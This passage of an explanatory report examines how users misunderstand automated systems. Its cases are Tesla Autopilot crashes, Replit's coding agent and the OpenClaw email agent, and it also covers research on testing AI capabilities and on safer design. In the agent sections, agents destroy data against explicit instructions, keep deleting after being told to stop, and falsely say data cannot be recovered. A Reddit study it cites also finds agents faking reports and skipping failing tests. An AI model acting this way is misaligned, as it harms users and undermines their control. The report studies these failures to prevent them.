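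McGee's car sounded an alert when he stopped paying attention, and if he ignored it, Autopilot shut off until he had put the car in park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that this happened 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. But a driver can't learn from an alert about attention which obstacles the car will fail to brake for, and McGee grew more comfortable with the car as he continued to have "good, successful drives", according to his testimony quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

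Tesla maintained that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. According to Fortune (2025), the company compared it to the many accidents distracted drivers have caused since the invention of the mobile phone. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial, partly because drivers might find it hard to learn about Autopilot's risks from the manual on the car's touchscreen. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). The verdict against the company was $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Bloom refused to overturn it in a decision made public in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla's appeal was pending when business groups filed a brief supporting the company in July, according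 to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

Such expectations may arise partly from marketing. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. Tesla's marketing had also described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by February 2026, which avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars.

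Tesla is contesting the ruling in court, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The state's ruling concerned what the advertising implied, and did not establish that the ads shaped the beliefs of any driver who crashed.

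### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. By his own account, posted on X at the time, the agent then ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

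Lemkin had expected his freeze instruction to prevent the agent from changing the live database, but it was only text that the agent was supposed to follow. He complained afterwards that he had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent then misled him about the remedy by saying that the data could not be recovered. If he had accepted this, he might have lost recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin and Masad agree on the main facts, though their posts contain far less detail than an accident investigation would. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. News reports widely repeated this, but a language model's explanation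 of its own behaviour is more generated text, not a record of what caused the behaviour.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to take no action without her approval. According to People Managing People, a publication for human-resources managers, she had tried the agent for weeks on a practice inbox, where it behaved well. On her real inbox, which was much larger, it wrote that it would delete every message older than 15 February that was not on her list of things to keep, and it started deleting them.

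The user typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the program. By then it had deleted a few hundred emails.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a task approaches that limit, an agent such as OpenClaw replaces the earlier part with a summary. In Yue's case, the summary left out her instruction to ask first, and she received no notice of the omission.

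This also explains why the trials were so misleading. Suppose an agent can take in 200,000 words and an average email has 300. It can read a practice inbox of 100 emails (30,000 words) without summarising anything, but it has to summarise a real inbox of 1,000 emails (300,000 words). Weeks of good behaviour on the practice inbox are therefore no evidence about whether the rule will survive summarising. Yue's expectation was reasonable given what she had tested, and she had no sign that the inbox's size would matter.

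Her check worked, since the agent announced its plan and she saw at once that it was wrong. Her typed orders, which were instructions in Critch and Krueger's terms, failed to stop it. She had to reach the computer and end the program, which was control in their terms.

### Failures that users report, and failures they miss

Lemkin and Yue are well known in their fields, and the harm they suffered was obvious. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for ordinary cases in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They defined a failure as an agent carrying out a task in a way its user did not expect, for example by doing more than requested or claiming to have done something it had not. They excluded cases in which the agent was unable to do the task.

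The researchers built a list of failure types from 120 posts, used a language model to search for types they had missed, and then had the model classify the whole collection. In a sample checked against human judgements, 95 per cent of the model's labels were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

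| Group | Share of reported failures | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on after progress has stopped |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action that never happened |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Taking a serious step without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounding surer than the evidence allows |
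| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | Skipping the failing tests |

Yue's and Lemkin's agents both broke an explicit instruction, a category that covers 13 per cent of the reports, and took a drastic step without asking, which covers another 4 per cent. The false statement about Replit's rollback feature fits a category for agents that misstate which tools they have.

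Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Each read short scenarios about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious each would be and how easy to notice. Participants expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Participants rated bypassing a security control, for example, as both serious and hard to notice.

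These are people's guesses about what they would notice. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects and counted how many participants missed, but this study did not test participants with planted failures. The answers about past experience have a related weakness, because users who missed a failure will say it never happened to them. Thirteen of 16 participants said they had met an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, while only 5 of 17 said they had met one that bypassed a security control. Bypassing security controls may be rarer, or users may notice it less often because it happens out of sight.

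Users also don't recall every failure they experience, which further distorts the evidence. When the survey began by asking participants to describe a time an agent had failed them, only half described a specific failure of the kind the study was about. Nobody mentioned flattery, although most of those later asked about it had experienced it. The number of Reddit reports in a category was also almost unrelated to the share of participants who had experienced that kind of failure (a correlation of 0.03).

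Participants may also misjudge which errors are serious. They rated misstatements about tools the least severe category, at 1.83 out of 5. Most such errors are probably trivial, as when an agent with Gmail access says it cannot send email, but Lemkin's agent made the same kind of error about the one tool that could restore his data.

To prevent a failure from recurring, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely than those who had experienced one to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. A better instruction would not have helped Yue, whose instruction was already clear but disappeared. Without permission to delete email, the agent could not have deleted it even after losing the instruction.

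### Whether a better-informed user would have prevented the harm

To test whether a misunderstanding explains an accident, one can ask whether the harm would still have happened if the user had held accurate beliefs about the same system. One can then ask whether it would have happened if the system had been different but the user's beliefs had stayed the same.

| Case | If the user had understood the system | If the system had been different |
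|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | The pilot would probably have added power by hand | An autothrottle that always kept a minimum speed would probably have prevented the crash |
| Tempe | Little difference, unless the operator had also watched the road | Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have prevented the crash |
| Key Largo | McGee might not have reached for the phone | A longer lockout might have kept Autopilot off |
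| Replit | Lemkin could have kept the agent away from live data | A separate development database would have protected the data |
| OpenClaw | Yue could have withheld permission to delete | A rule stored outside the summarised text would have survived |

The Asiana crash is the clearest case of misunderstanding. The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, but the pilots expected it to do something else. They could still have avoided the crash without understanding the autothrottle's HOLD mode, because the cockpit displayed their airspeed throughout. The design was also open to criticism. KQED reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem, and Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept protecting the plane's speed. Asiana had an interest in making this argument, since it shifted some of the blame away from its own pilots.

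The Uber crash in Tempe is the weakest example of a user misunderstanding the system. Uber employed an operator because it already expected the software to fail sometimes. The NTSB concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact if she had been watching. Volvo had built the car with an emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two might have interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the margin is large enough to suggest that the system would have helped.

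Complacency should not be counted as a misunderstanding of the system. If everyone who looked away for five seconds were said to hold a false belief that nothing would happen in that time, every lapse of attention would count as a misunderstanding, and the explanation would be impossible to refute. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, because an operator who knows the risk and looks away needs something that keeps her attention, not another lesson on how the car works.

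McGee's crash lies between these two. If his testimony is accurate, a false belief made reaching for his phone seem safe. But people also reach for phones in cars with no automation, so he might have done it anyway. Because he killed someone, he also has a reason to remember having trusted the car. The record of 23 shut-offs is better evidence, because it predates the crash and shows that he often left the driving to the car. It doesn't show whether he did so out of a mistaken belief or out of habit.

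In the two agent cases, the deletion began with a defect, because each agent broke a clear instruction from its user. A user could have prevented the harm by knowing that an agent may ignore or lose an explicit rule, but that would have meant knowing about the defect. Yue could not have learned in advance which of her instructions a summary would leave out, whereas pilots can learn the fixed conditions under which an autothrottle stops controlling speed.

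The users' beliefs still affected how much damage the defects could do. Because Lemkin and Yue thought their instructions would hold, neither had set up a second safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Yue sent two messages before she went to the computer, and the agent kept deleting in the meantime. Lemkin limited his loss by doubting what the agent told him about recovery. A more accurate mental model would have led both users to rely less on the agents to follow instructions, though it would not have fixed either agent.

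This test is too easy to pass, because in hindsight one can nearly always name a fact that would have prevented the accident if the user had known it. A fairer test is whether the user could have learned that fact beforehand and had any reason to look for it. The Asiana pilots depended on training and documentation that left the relevant fact unclear. Yue had tested her agent for weeks, which is more than most users do.

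### Why incidents cannot give a rate

None of these cases shows how often misunderstanding leads to harm. Accident records leave out the times people used a system without an accident. NHTSA's 467 crashes involved a model range of about two million cars, but calculating a risk per mile requires knowing how far those cars travelled on Autopilot. Similarly, about 2.7 per cent of the Reddit posts described a failure, but that share depends on what people choose to write about and doesn't measure how often agents fail.

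Even if most people in accidents held a false belief about the system, that belief may not have raised their risk. Suppose the user misunderstood the system in 80 out of 100 accidents, and that users with and without the misunderstanding use the system equally often. If 80 per cent of all users share the misunderstanding, they have accidents at the same rate as everyone else. If only 20 per cent share it, they have accidents at 16 times the rate of the others. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the accident files alone. They would also have to ask users who have not had an accident what they believe.

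## Testing a system to tell its users what it can do

Some users in these accidents could have learned the fact they were missing, but nothing prompted them to look for it. Since users often don't know what to ask, one remedy is a computer program that tests the system in many situations, works out what it can do and under which conditions, and describes the results in words the user already knows.

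Much of this work comes from Siddharth Srivastava's group at Arizona State University. The group's programs observe a system's behaviour without inspecting how it makes decisions. The developer has to let a program run the system in a simulator, but can keep the underlying software private. Verma and colleagues expect this arrangement to suit regulators as well as users.

### Questioning an agent that plays a video game

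The main example is a game modelled on "The Legend of Zelda". The hero, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. An AI agent plays by using keystrokes that turn Link, move him one cell at a time or make him act on whatever he is facing.

A user would learn very little from a list of these keys. Two agents could have the same keys, yet one might be able to reach and defeat the monster while the other wandered about. A capability, such as defeating the monster, depends on how the agent plans and what it has learned, so an update can change the agent's capabilities without changing its keys.

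The program starts with a vocabulary of simple conditions that a user would understand, such as "the monster is alive", "this cell is empty" and "Link has the key". Each condition comes with a rule for checking it in the game. The program then works in five steps:

1. It gives the agent random tasks and records every state the game passes through.
2. It translates each state into the user's vocabulary and drops repeats, since many different moments look the same in these terms.
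3. It treats each remaining change as a candidate capability. If the monster was alive before a change and defeated after it, the agent can apparently defeat monsters.
4. It replaces particular names and places with general ones, so that a fight between two particular cells becomes a fight between any two neighbouring cells, and it merges candidates that match.
5. It tests each candidate to find out which conditions matter.

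The last step is necessary because a record of a few games can be misleading. Suppose Link happened to be carrying the key whenever he defeated the monster. The program considers three hypotheses: he must have the key, he must not have it, or the key is irrelevant. The record already rules out the second. To decide between the other two, the program looks for a task on which they predict different results. It puts Link beside a live monster without the key and asks the agent to reach a state in which the monster is gone. If the agent succeeds, the program discards the hypothesis that Link needs the key.

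The agent doesn't have the user's vocabulary, so the program defines each task by a starting state and a goal state. The agent uses its own methods to get from one to the other, and the program records only whether it reached the goal state.

The program saves a great deal of work by considering one condition at a time. With ten conditions, each of which could be required, forbidden or irrelevant, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of requirements. The program can find the right one by discarding two hypotheses for each condition, or 20 in all. It works out the capability's effects in the same way.

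For the fight with the monster, the program produced this description:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The monster is alive | The monster is defeated |
| The monster is in cell 2 | Cell 2 is empty |
| The player is next to the monster | The player is not next to the monster |
| The player is in cell 1 | No change |

The key does not appear, because the agent can defeat the monster with or without it.

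### What the proofs cover

Verma and colleagues proved that the finished descriptions account for every recorded change, and that they contain as many conditions and effects as the evidence supports. They also proved that whenever the conditions in a description hold, the agent can bring about the effects. If the program records random games without limit, then with probability 1 it will eventually find every capability that the vocabulary can express.

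These results assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the program can see the whole state of the game, and that the rules do not change during testing. They also assume that the vocabulary is adequate for describing what the agent can do.

A less obvious assumption is that when several states have the same description in the user's vocabulary, the agent can get from any one of them to any other. In the game, Link must face the monster to strike it, but the vocabulary has no term for the direction he is facing. This omission does no harm because he can always turn around.

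The assumption would fail for the user whose agent cleaned up her folder if the vocabulary could express only whether a file is in the folder. A file in the trash and a permanently deleted file would then look the same, even though the agent cannot move a permanently deleted file back to the trash. The program would report that the agent can remove files from the folder, which the user already knew. Someone has to think of the distinction between the trash and permanent deletion before the program can test for it.

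### Whether people can use the descriptions

To see whether the descriptions help, the same researchers recruited 108 people online and split them into two equal groups. Everyone learned the rules of the game. One group then read what each key does, and the other read descriptions of six capabilities the program had found. Participants saw five pairs of pictures and, for each pair, chose which of several sequences would take the game from the first picture to the second.

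After screening out careless responses, the researchers analysed answers from 41 people who had read about keys and 43 who had read about capabilities. The capability group got more answers right and was faster on all five questions, with a statistically significant difference in speed each time.

The first group had harder work, however. On one question, they had to trace strings of more than ten key presses across the grid, while the second group followed a sequence of larger steps, such as picking up the key. The comparison shows that capabilities are a more convenient unit than key presses, but neither group had a well-written manual, so it doesn't show whether the program's descriptions are better than one.

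Another part of the study tested comprehension more directly by asking the 43 people in the capability group to choose a short summary for each description from a list of eight. Everyone chose correctly for four of the six capabilities, including "defeat Ganon". For going to the door, 91 per cent were right. For picking up the key, 84 per cent were right, and the rest chose "break key". Most people therefore understood the descriptions, but nobody tested whether reading them stops a user from giving an agent a job it can't do.

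### Finding what an update took away

A description can go out of date when the system changes. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with its battery half full but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who don't know this will schedule too many samples and may put several missions at risk.

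Watching the updated rover may not reveal the problem. If it collects a sample in a situation where it previously could not, an observer learns that it has gained an ability. A lost ability leaves no such sign, because the rover may avoid situations where it would now fail.

The researchers' program uses the old description and a few observations of the new system to work out which parts have probably changed, then tests those parts. For example, it can set the simulated rover to half charge and give it a plan for collecting a sample. The rover completes none of the plan, which contradicts the old description. The program can also detect a lost ability when the system always chooses the shortest plan. If the rover now recharges before a job that used to take one step, the one-step plan is probably no longer available.

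Nayyar and colleagues found that this took much less effort than learning a new description from scratch, and that the effort was proportional to how much had changed. A developer could therefore publish a list of changed abilities with each update. That would have helped the inspector who kept trusting an adviser about steel parts after it was updated. But like the original method, this one assumes that actions have fixed results and that the vocabulary still fits the system.

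### When the same command can have several results

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the approach to commands with uncertain results. In one illustrative example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. The command leaves the robot holding the item 70 per cent of the time and out of charge 20 per cent of the time, and has no effect the remaining 10 per cent.

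The program first finds which results are possible, using the same three hypotheses for each condition, and then estimates the probability of each result by counting. If the vocabulary is adequate and an observer can tell the possible results apart, the estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of trials grows. Unlike the program for the Zelda-like game, this one needs a list of the system's commands at the start.

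In tests on simulated agents, it matched an earlier method's best accuracy using at most 4 per cent as many samples. It learned from problems with no more than seven objects, and its descriptions remained accurate on larger ones.

If a command destroys data once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. A description based on 100 trials will probably leave out the data loss. Users should therefore know how many trials a description is based on before relying on it for a command that could do serious harm.

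### Questioning agents built on language models

In December 2025 the group applied the idea to agents that use language models. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) defines each capability by a goal, such as a clean kitchen, and records every possible outcome when the agent pursues it. The descriptions can also include alternative conditions, whereas the earlier ones could only list conditions that must all hold. For example, a cleaning robot might succeed if it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or already at its charger.

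The program keeps two descriptions of each capability. Suppose a robot has so far cleaned the kitchen only when it started in the hall with a full battery. The pessimistic description covers only that situation. Under the optimistic one, the robot will do equally well from anywhere, because no test has shown otherwise. Their predictions differ for a robot that starts in the bedroom, so the program should test that next. It searches for sequences of goals for which the two descriptions' predictions differ most, has the agent attempt them repeatedly, and updates both descriptions.

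Every description that fits the test results lies between these two. Bramblett and colleagues proved that when the two match, they are correct, provided that testing has produced every possible effect and the vocabulary can express the agent's capabilities. Testing normally stops before they match, and the program returns the pessimistic description, which is safer because it leaves out untested situations.

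Two of the agents they tested show how odd the results can be:

| Agent | Goal | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, moving through a small grid | Reach the north-west quarter | Succeeds 10% of the time; also picks up a key and opens a door unnecessarily |
| The same | Get the blue key, in the south-west quarter | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
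| Llama 3.1 8B, directing a simulated robot | Put the green block on the yellow block | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |

Few users would guess that an agent that could fetch a key from across the grid would fail when it started near the key. The robot had trouble because its vision software often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together.

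Descriptions from chosen tests had about 60 per cent less error than those from random tests for the agent in the grid, and about 20 per cent less for the robot. The gain was smaller for the robot because its erratic behaviour made each test less informative. In a block-stacking problem with a conventional planning program, random testing took 19 times as many trials as chosen tests to reach the same accuracy.

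Both language models were small, and current ones would probably do better at these tasks, so these failures are weak evidence about agents in 2026. The difficulty of summarising what an agent can do may last longer. Bramblett and colleagues tried merging descriptions that differed only in the objects or places involved, as the earlier program did with neighbouring cells. The merged descriptions were inaccurate because the agent in the grid could get the key from some quarters but not from others with the same connections. They had to describe each case separately, which made the result more accurate but longer. They did not test whether users could follow it.

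### Explaining a plan by correcting the user

A complete description of a system may contain hundreds of facts, even if the user is wrong about only one of them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes telling the user only the facts she needs to understand what the system is doing.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the risk of toppling expects three steps and sees four. The robot should tell her that it must tuck in its arm before moving. Telling her that the plan is the best one available won't help, because she thinks the three-step plan would work.

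To make this precise, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan that M allows. Here a model is a list of what each action requires and causes. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model, M_R, but not in the user's model, M_H:

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′, in which the plan is as good as any other:

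C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

The robot's plan has four steps and the user's has three. After she learns that the robot must tuck in its arm, the shortest plan she can think of also has four steps, so the robot's plan makes sense to her. The program searches through possible corrections to find the shortest explanation that has this effect.

The shortest explanation can leave some of the user's other mistakes uncorrected. This user still doesn't know that the robot must lower its body, or that tucking in its arm does this automatically. If she later learned only the first fact, the plan would look wrong again, because it has no separate step for lowering the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, after which no further correction can make the plan look wrong. Telling the user about every difference between the two models would be safer still, but she might not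 read it all.

Some evidence suggests that people find such corrections natural. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up, students received a map and a plan and had to explain the plan to a teammate by correcting the teammate's picture of the map. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that people in these map studies understood such explanations and thought them necessary. However, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users prefer some corrections to others that are equivalent in theory, so the shortest explanation may not be the most helpful.

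The method assumes that the program knows what the user believes, which is difficult to establish. It also assumes that the user reasons perfectly from those beliefs. People don't, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that studies have still found the explanations useful in many scenarios.

A more serious gap is that the method explains only plans that look wrong to the user. The folder user thought deleted files would go to the trash, so a plan to delete old files would have looked as good to her as any other, and the program would have explained nothing. To catch her mistake, it would have to compare the outcome she expected with the real one, even when she didn't object to the plan.

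### Too many capabilities to list

The agents in these experiments worked in small environments. A general-purpose agent can write software, book travel and edit photographs, and it can combine these capabilities. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions describe its surroundings. A goal may require each condition to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ possible goals, or about 3.5 billion. Bramblett and colleagues kept the number manageable by testing only goals that concern a single condition. With 20 conditions, there are at most 40 such goals.

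They suggest that the relevant goals will depend on what a user is doing. The program for the Zelda-like game can likewise cover only the conditions that interest her. This shortens the list but relies on her to know what is relevant. The folder user would have asked about sorting and finding duplicates, and the list might never have mentioned recovery. A developer who has seen many users' accidents is better placed to choose, and could include facts about permanent deletion even if nobody asked.

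Tests can also miss a behavior if the testing environment lacks the conditions that produce it. A program that queried Summer Yue's email agent only in her practice inbox would have found that it always waited for approval. To discover that it didn't always wait, the program would have needed a much larger inbox and would have had to include the length of the task's record among the conditions it considered.

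### What a finite number of tests can certify

Testing cannot establish every kind of claim, even with the right vocabulary and a good simulator. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) separates claims about average performance from claims about rules, such as "it always adds correctly".

Average performance is fairly easy to measure. About 2,400 random tests are enough to estimate a success rate to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the system is. The tests must come from the same mix of tasks that users will bring. If the system serves many unrelated groups of users, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of groups, but groups with similar tasks can share tests.

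For rules, they proved a negative result. Suppose each possible input is a string of n bits, and let C be the number of inputs on which the system fails. A tester may try T inputs, choosing each in light of earlier answers, and must then estimate C to within M. The system can be anything that a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, can compute within a certain size. That size may be quite small, growing only in proportion to n. For sufficiently large n, if

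T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

then no tester can achieve this accuracy with a probability of at least 2/3 for every such system.

The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. The chance that any of the T tests lands in the block is at most 1/4. If none does, the two systems give identical answers on every test. The tester must give the same estimate for both, and because their true failure counts differ by 2M + 1, the estimate is wrong by more than M for at least one. If the two systems are equally likely, the tester therefore fails at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time, which is more than the permitted 1/3. Limiting the systems to simple ones doesn't help, because a small circuit can check whether an input lies in the block.

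For example, a system that takes 40-bit inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. By the same argument, a million tests cannot reliably distinguish a perfect system from one that fails on about 275,000 of them. That is only one input in four million, so the system's average performance would still be excellent, but the failures matter if one of them would be catastrophic or if an attacker is looking for them.

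The result applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs and must allow for every system in the class. It does not cover methods that inspect a system's internal workings. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks but have not proved it. Certification may still be possible for more restricted classes, and they give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in chosen positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss a wrong one about one time in a million.

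This also explains how Srivastava's group can prove its descriptions correct after a limited number of tests. Their assumptions connect situations the program has tested with situations it hasn't. If defeating the monster depends only on the conditions in the vocabulary, a success between one pair of cells is evidence about every other pair. An agent that fails in one cell for no reason the vocabulary can express breaks that assumption, and the agent in the grid came close to doing so when it could get the key from some places but not others. A user can treat a description of such an agent as a good account of what it usually does, but not as proof that it will never permanently delete a file. Removing its permission to delete files permanently would be a firmer guarantee than any number of tests.

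## Making sure the user understands, through training, design and law

An accurate description of a system doesn't help a user who never reads it or can't follow it. Companies can train people to use a system or design it so that users need to know less, and lawmakers can require both. Srivastava proposes a way to judge the result for systems of any internal design.

### Two principles and five measures

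Srivastava begins with a common-sense principle, P1, that an AI system should make it easy for its operators to use it safely. An operator is anyone with the right to give the system instructions. In a self-driving car, the operators could be all the passengers or only adults who have passed an exam, depending on whose instructions the car obeys.

Four measures show how well a system meets P1:

- E1: how wide a range of people can operate it
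- E2: how easily they can change what it does
- E3: which tasks they can use it for
- E4: what guarantees of safety it offers, ideally an upper limit on the expected harm under stated conditions

A company can usually offer a stronger guarantee by restricting who operates the system. But P1 doesn't count the training needed to become an operator, which Srivastava sees as its main flaw. After an accident, the maker of an unsafe system can always say the user had too little training.

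Suppose a company requires a 40-hour course for its warehouse robot. Trained operators use the robot safely on 99 per cent of jobs, and untrained operators on 60 per cent. If trained operators do only a fifth of the jobs, the overall rate of safe use is 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 60 = 67.8 per cent. Under P1 the company could still report 99 per cent, because it would count only qualified operators.

Srivastava's second principle, P2, closes this gap. Under P2, a system should make it easy for its operators to learn to use it safely, and anyone qualified to start learning counts as an operator. P2 adds a fifth measure, E5, for how easy the system is to learn, including what people must already know, what the training costs and whether they can train on the job. Under E5, the 40-hour course counts against the robot. Srivastava wants the system itself to do much of the teaching. Tutoring software can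 already estimate what a student doesn't know, and an AI system could use the same methods to introduce new functions as its operator becomes ready for them.

He leaves quantifying the five measures to later research. E5 will be hard to measure, because training can improve people's understanding without making them safer. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who watched a longer video about a writing assistant understood the assistant better but accepted more of its mistakes. A good test of E5 would therefore measure what people do after training, such as how many planted errors they catch.

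### A vacuum cleaner, an industrial robot and an agent

Srivastava compares a robot vacuum cleaner with an industrial robot. The table adds a general-purpose agent of the kind that tidied the user's folder.

| Measure | Robot vacuum | Industrial robot | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: operators | Almost anyone | Trained staff | Anyone who can type |
| E2: changing what it does | Easy, with few options | Only skilled engineers can do it | Easy to request, harder to get exactly right |
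| E3: tasks | Cleaning floors | A fixed set | Almost anything on a computer |
| E4: safety | Little damage is possible | Limits on speed, closed-off areas, stop controls | Depends on the permissions the user grants |
| E5: learning | Minutes | Specialised training | Quick to start, slow to learn its limits |

The first two machines are acceptably safe for different reasons. A vacuum cleaner can do little worse than pull on a loose cable. An industrial robot could kill someone, so factories keep people out of its way while it moves and let only engineers change its program. The agent has neither protection, because it is as open to beginners as the vacuum cleaner and a beginner can give it a new and dangerous task in one sentence. Srivastava thinks P1 is enough for vacuum cleaners but recommends P2 for systems that many non-experts will use for many different tasks.

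A design can restrict what a machine does without taking control away from people. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good designs can have a great deal of both automation and human control, and rejects the common scale on which more automation always means less control. One of his examples is an interlock, a device that blocks an action until conditions are safe. Pilots can't engage reverse thrust on a jet engine until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, so the interlock protects even a pilot who has forgotten the rule.

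Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the automatic flight-control system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and the pilots were not trained to override it. The pilots were highly qualified operators by any ordinary standard and would have counted as such under P1. E5 would have exposed the problem, because nobody can learn to use a system safely without knowing it exists.

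### Showing the plan before work starts

*AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes three points at which designers can help a user. Before work starts, the system can restate its interpretation of what she wants so that she can correct it. It can let her see and change how it will do the job. Afterwards, it can help her understand and check the result. Bansal and colleagues list twelve challenges in the same area, including showing the user what the agent is about to do, showing her what side effects its work had, and deciding how much detail to give her.

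A preview of the plan covers the first two points. It can't just list every operation, because an AI system often works so differently from a person that the list would mean nothing to the user. Terry and colleagues call this difference the process gulf. One way to bridge it is a surrogate process, a simplified version of the work that the user can edit. For example, a programming tool can show a plain-language outline, let the user change it, and write code to match. But because the outline is simplified, the code may contain things it leaves out.

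Previews also help only if users can spot a bad plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agent could work well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out, but people readily trusted wrong plans that looked plausible.

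This fits the evidence from coding agents. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans, so they do engage with them, but they can object only to what a plan shows. "Remove 200 old files" would have looked fine to the folder user, while "Permanently delete 200 files, including one contract" would probably have stopped her. The second version is hardly longer, but it states the outcome and picks out the item most likely to matter. To write it, the agent has to recognise that people usually keep contracts.

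### Undo instead of approval

To prevent a harm at an approval prompt, the user has to foresee it, whereas undo lets her respond after she has seen it. For example, it is much easier to notice that a contract is missing than to work out from a command that running it will remove the contract.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful deletions. If the user must approve each one, and refuses as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, she will stop about 14. If the agent instead deletes without asking but keeps the deleted files for 30 days, and she notices 70 of the losses in that time, she can restore them. As long as restoring a file is quick, undo protects her better than approval whenever the share of losses she notices in time is larger than the share of harmful requests she would refuse.

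In two of the cases described earlier, the agent went beyond its instructions and the user was able to undo the damage. Nick Davidov recovered his family's photographs through iCloud, and Jason Lemkin restored his database with Replit's rollback. Two cases can't show how often undo would succeed, and people who lose their files for good may be less likely to learn that a recovery feature existed.

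Undo can't recall an email, a payment or a leaked password. It doesn't help with a defect that nobody discovers, and a 30-day recovery period is too short for a tax record that the user opens once a year. It also doesn't teach users how agents work. If the agent had used the trash, the folder user would have been right about deletion without learning anything, and the next agent she tried might delete files permanently. Designing the system to match what users already believe is still a good choice for most of them, because it is easier than correcting the belief in millions of people.

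### Prompts only for what cannot be undone

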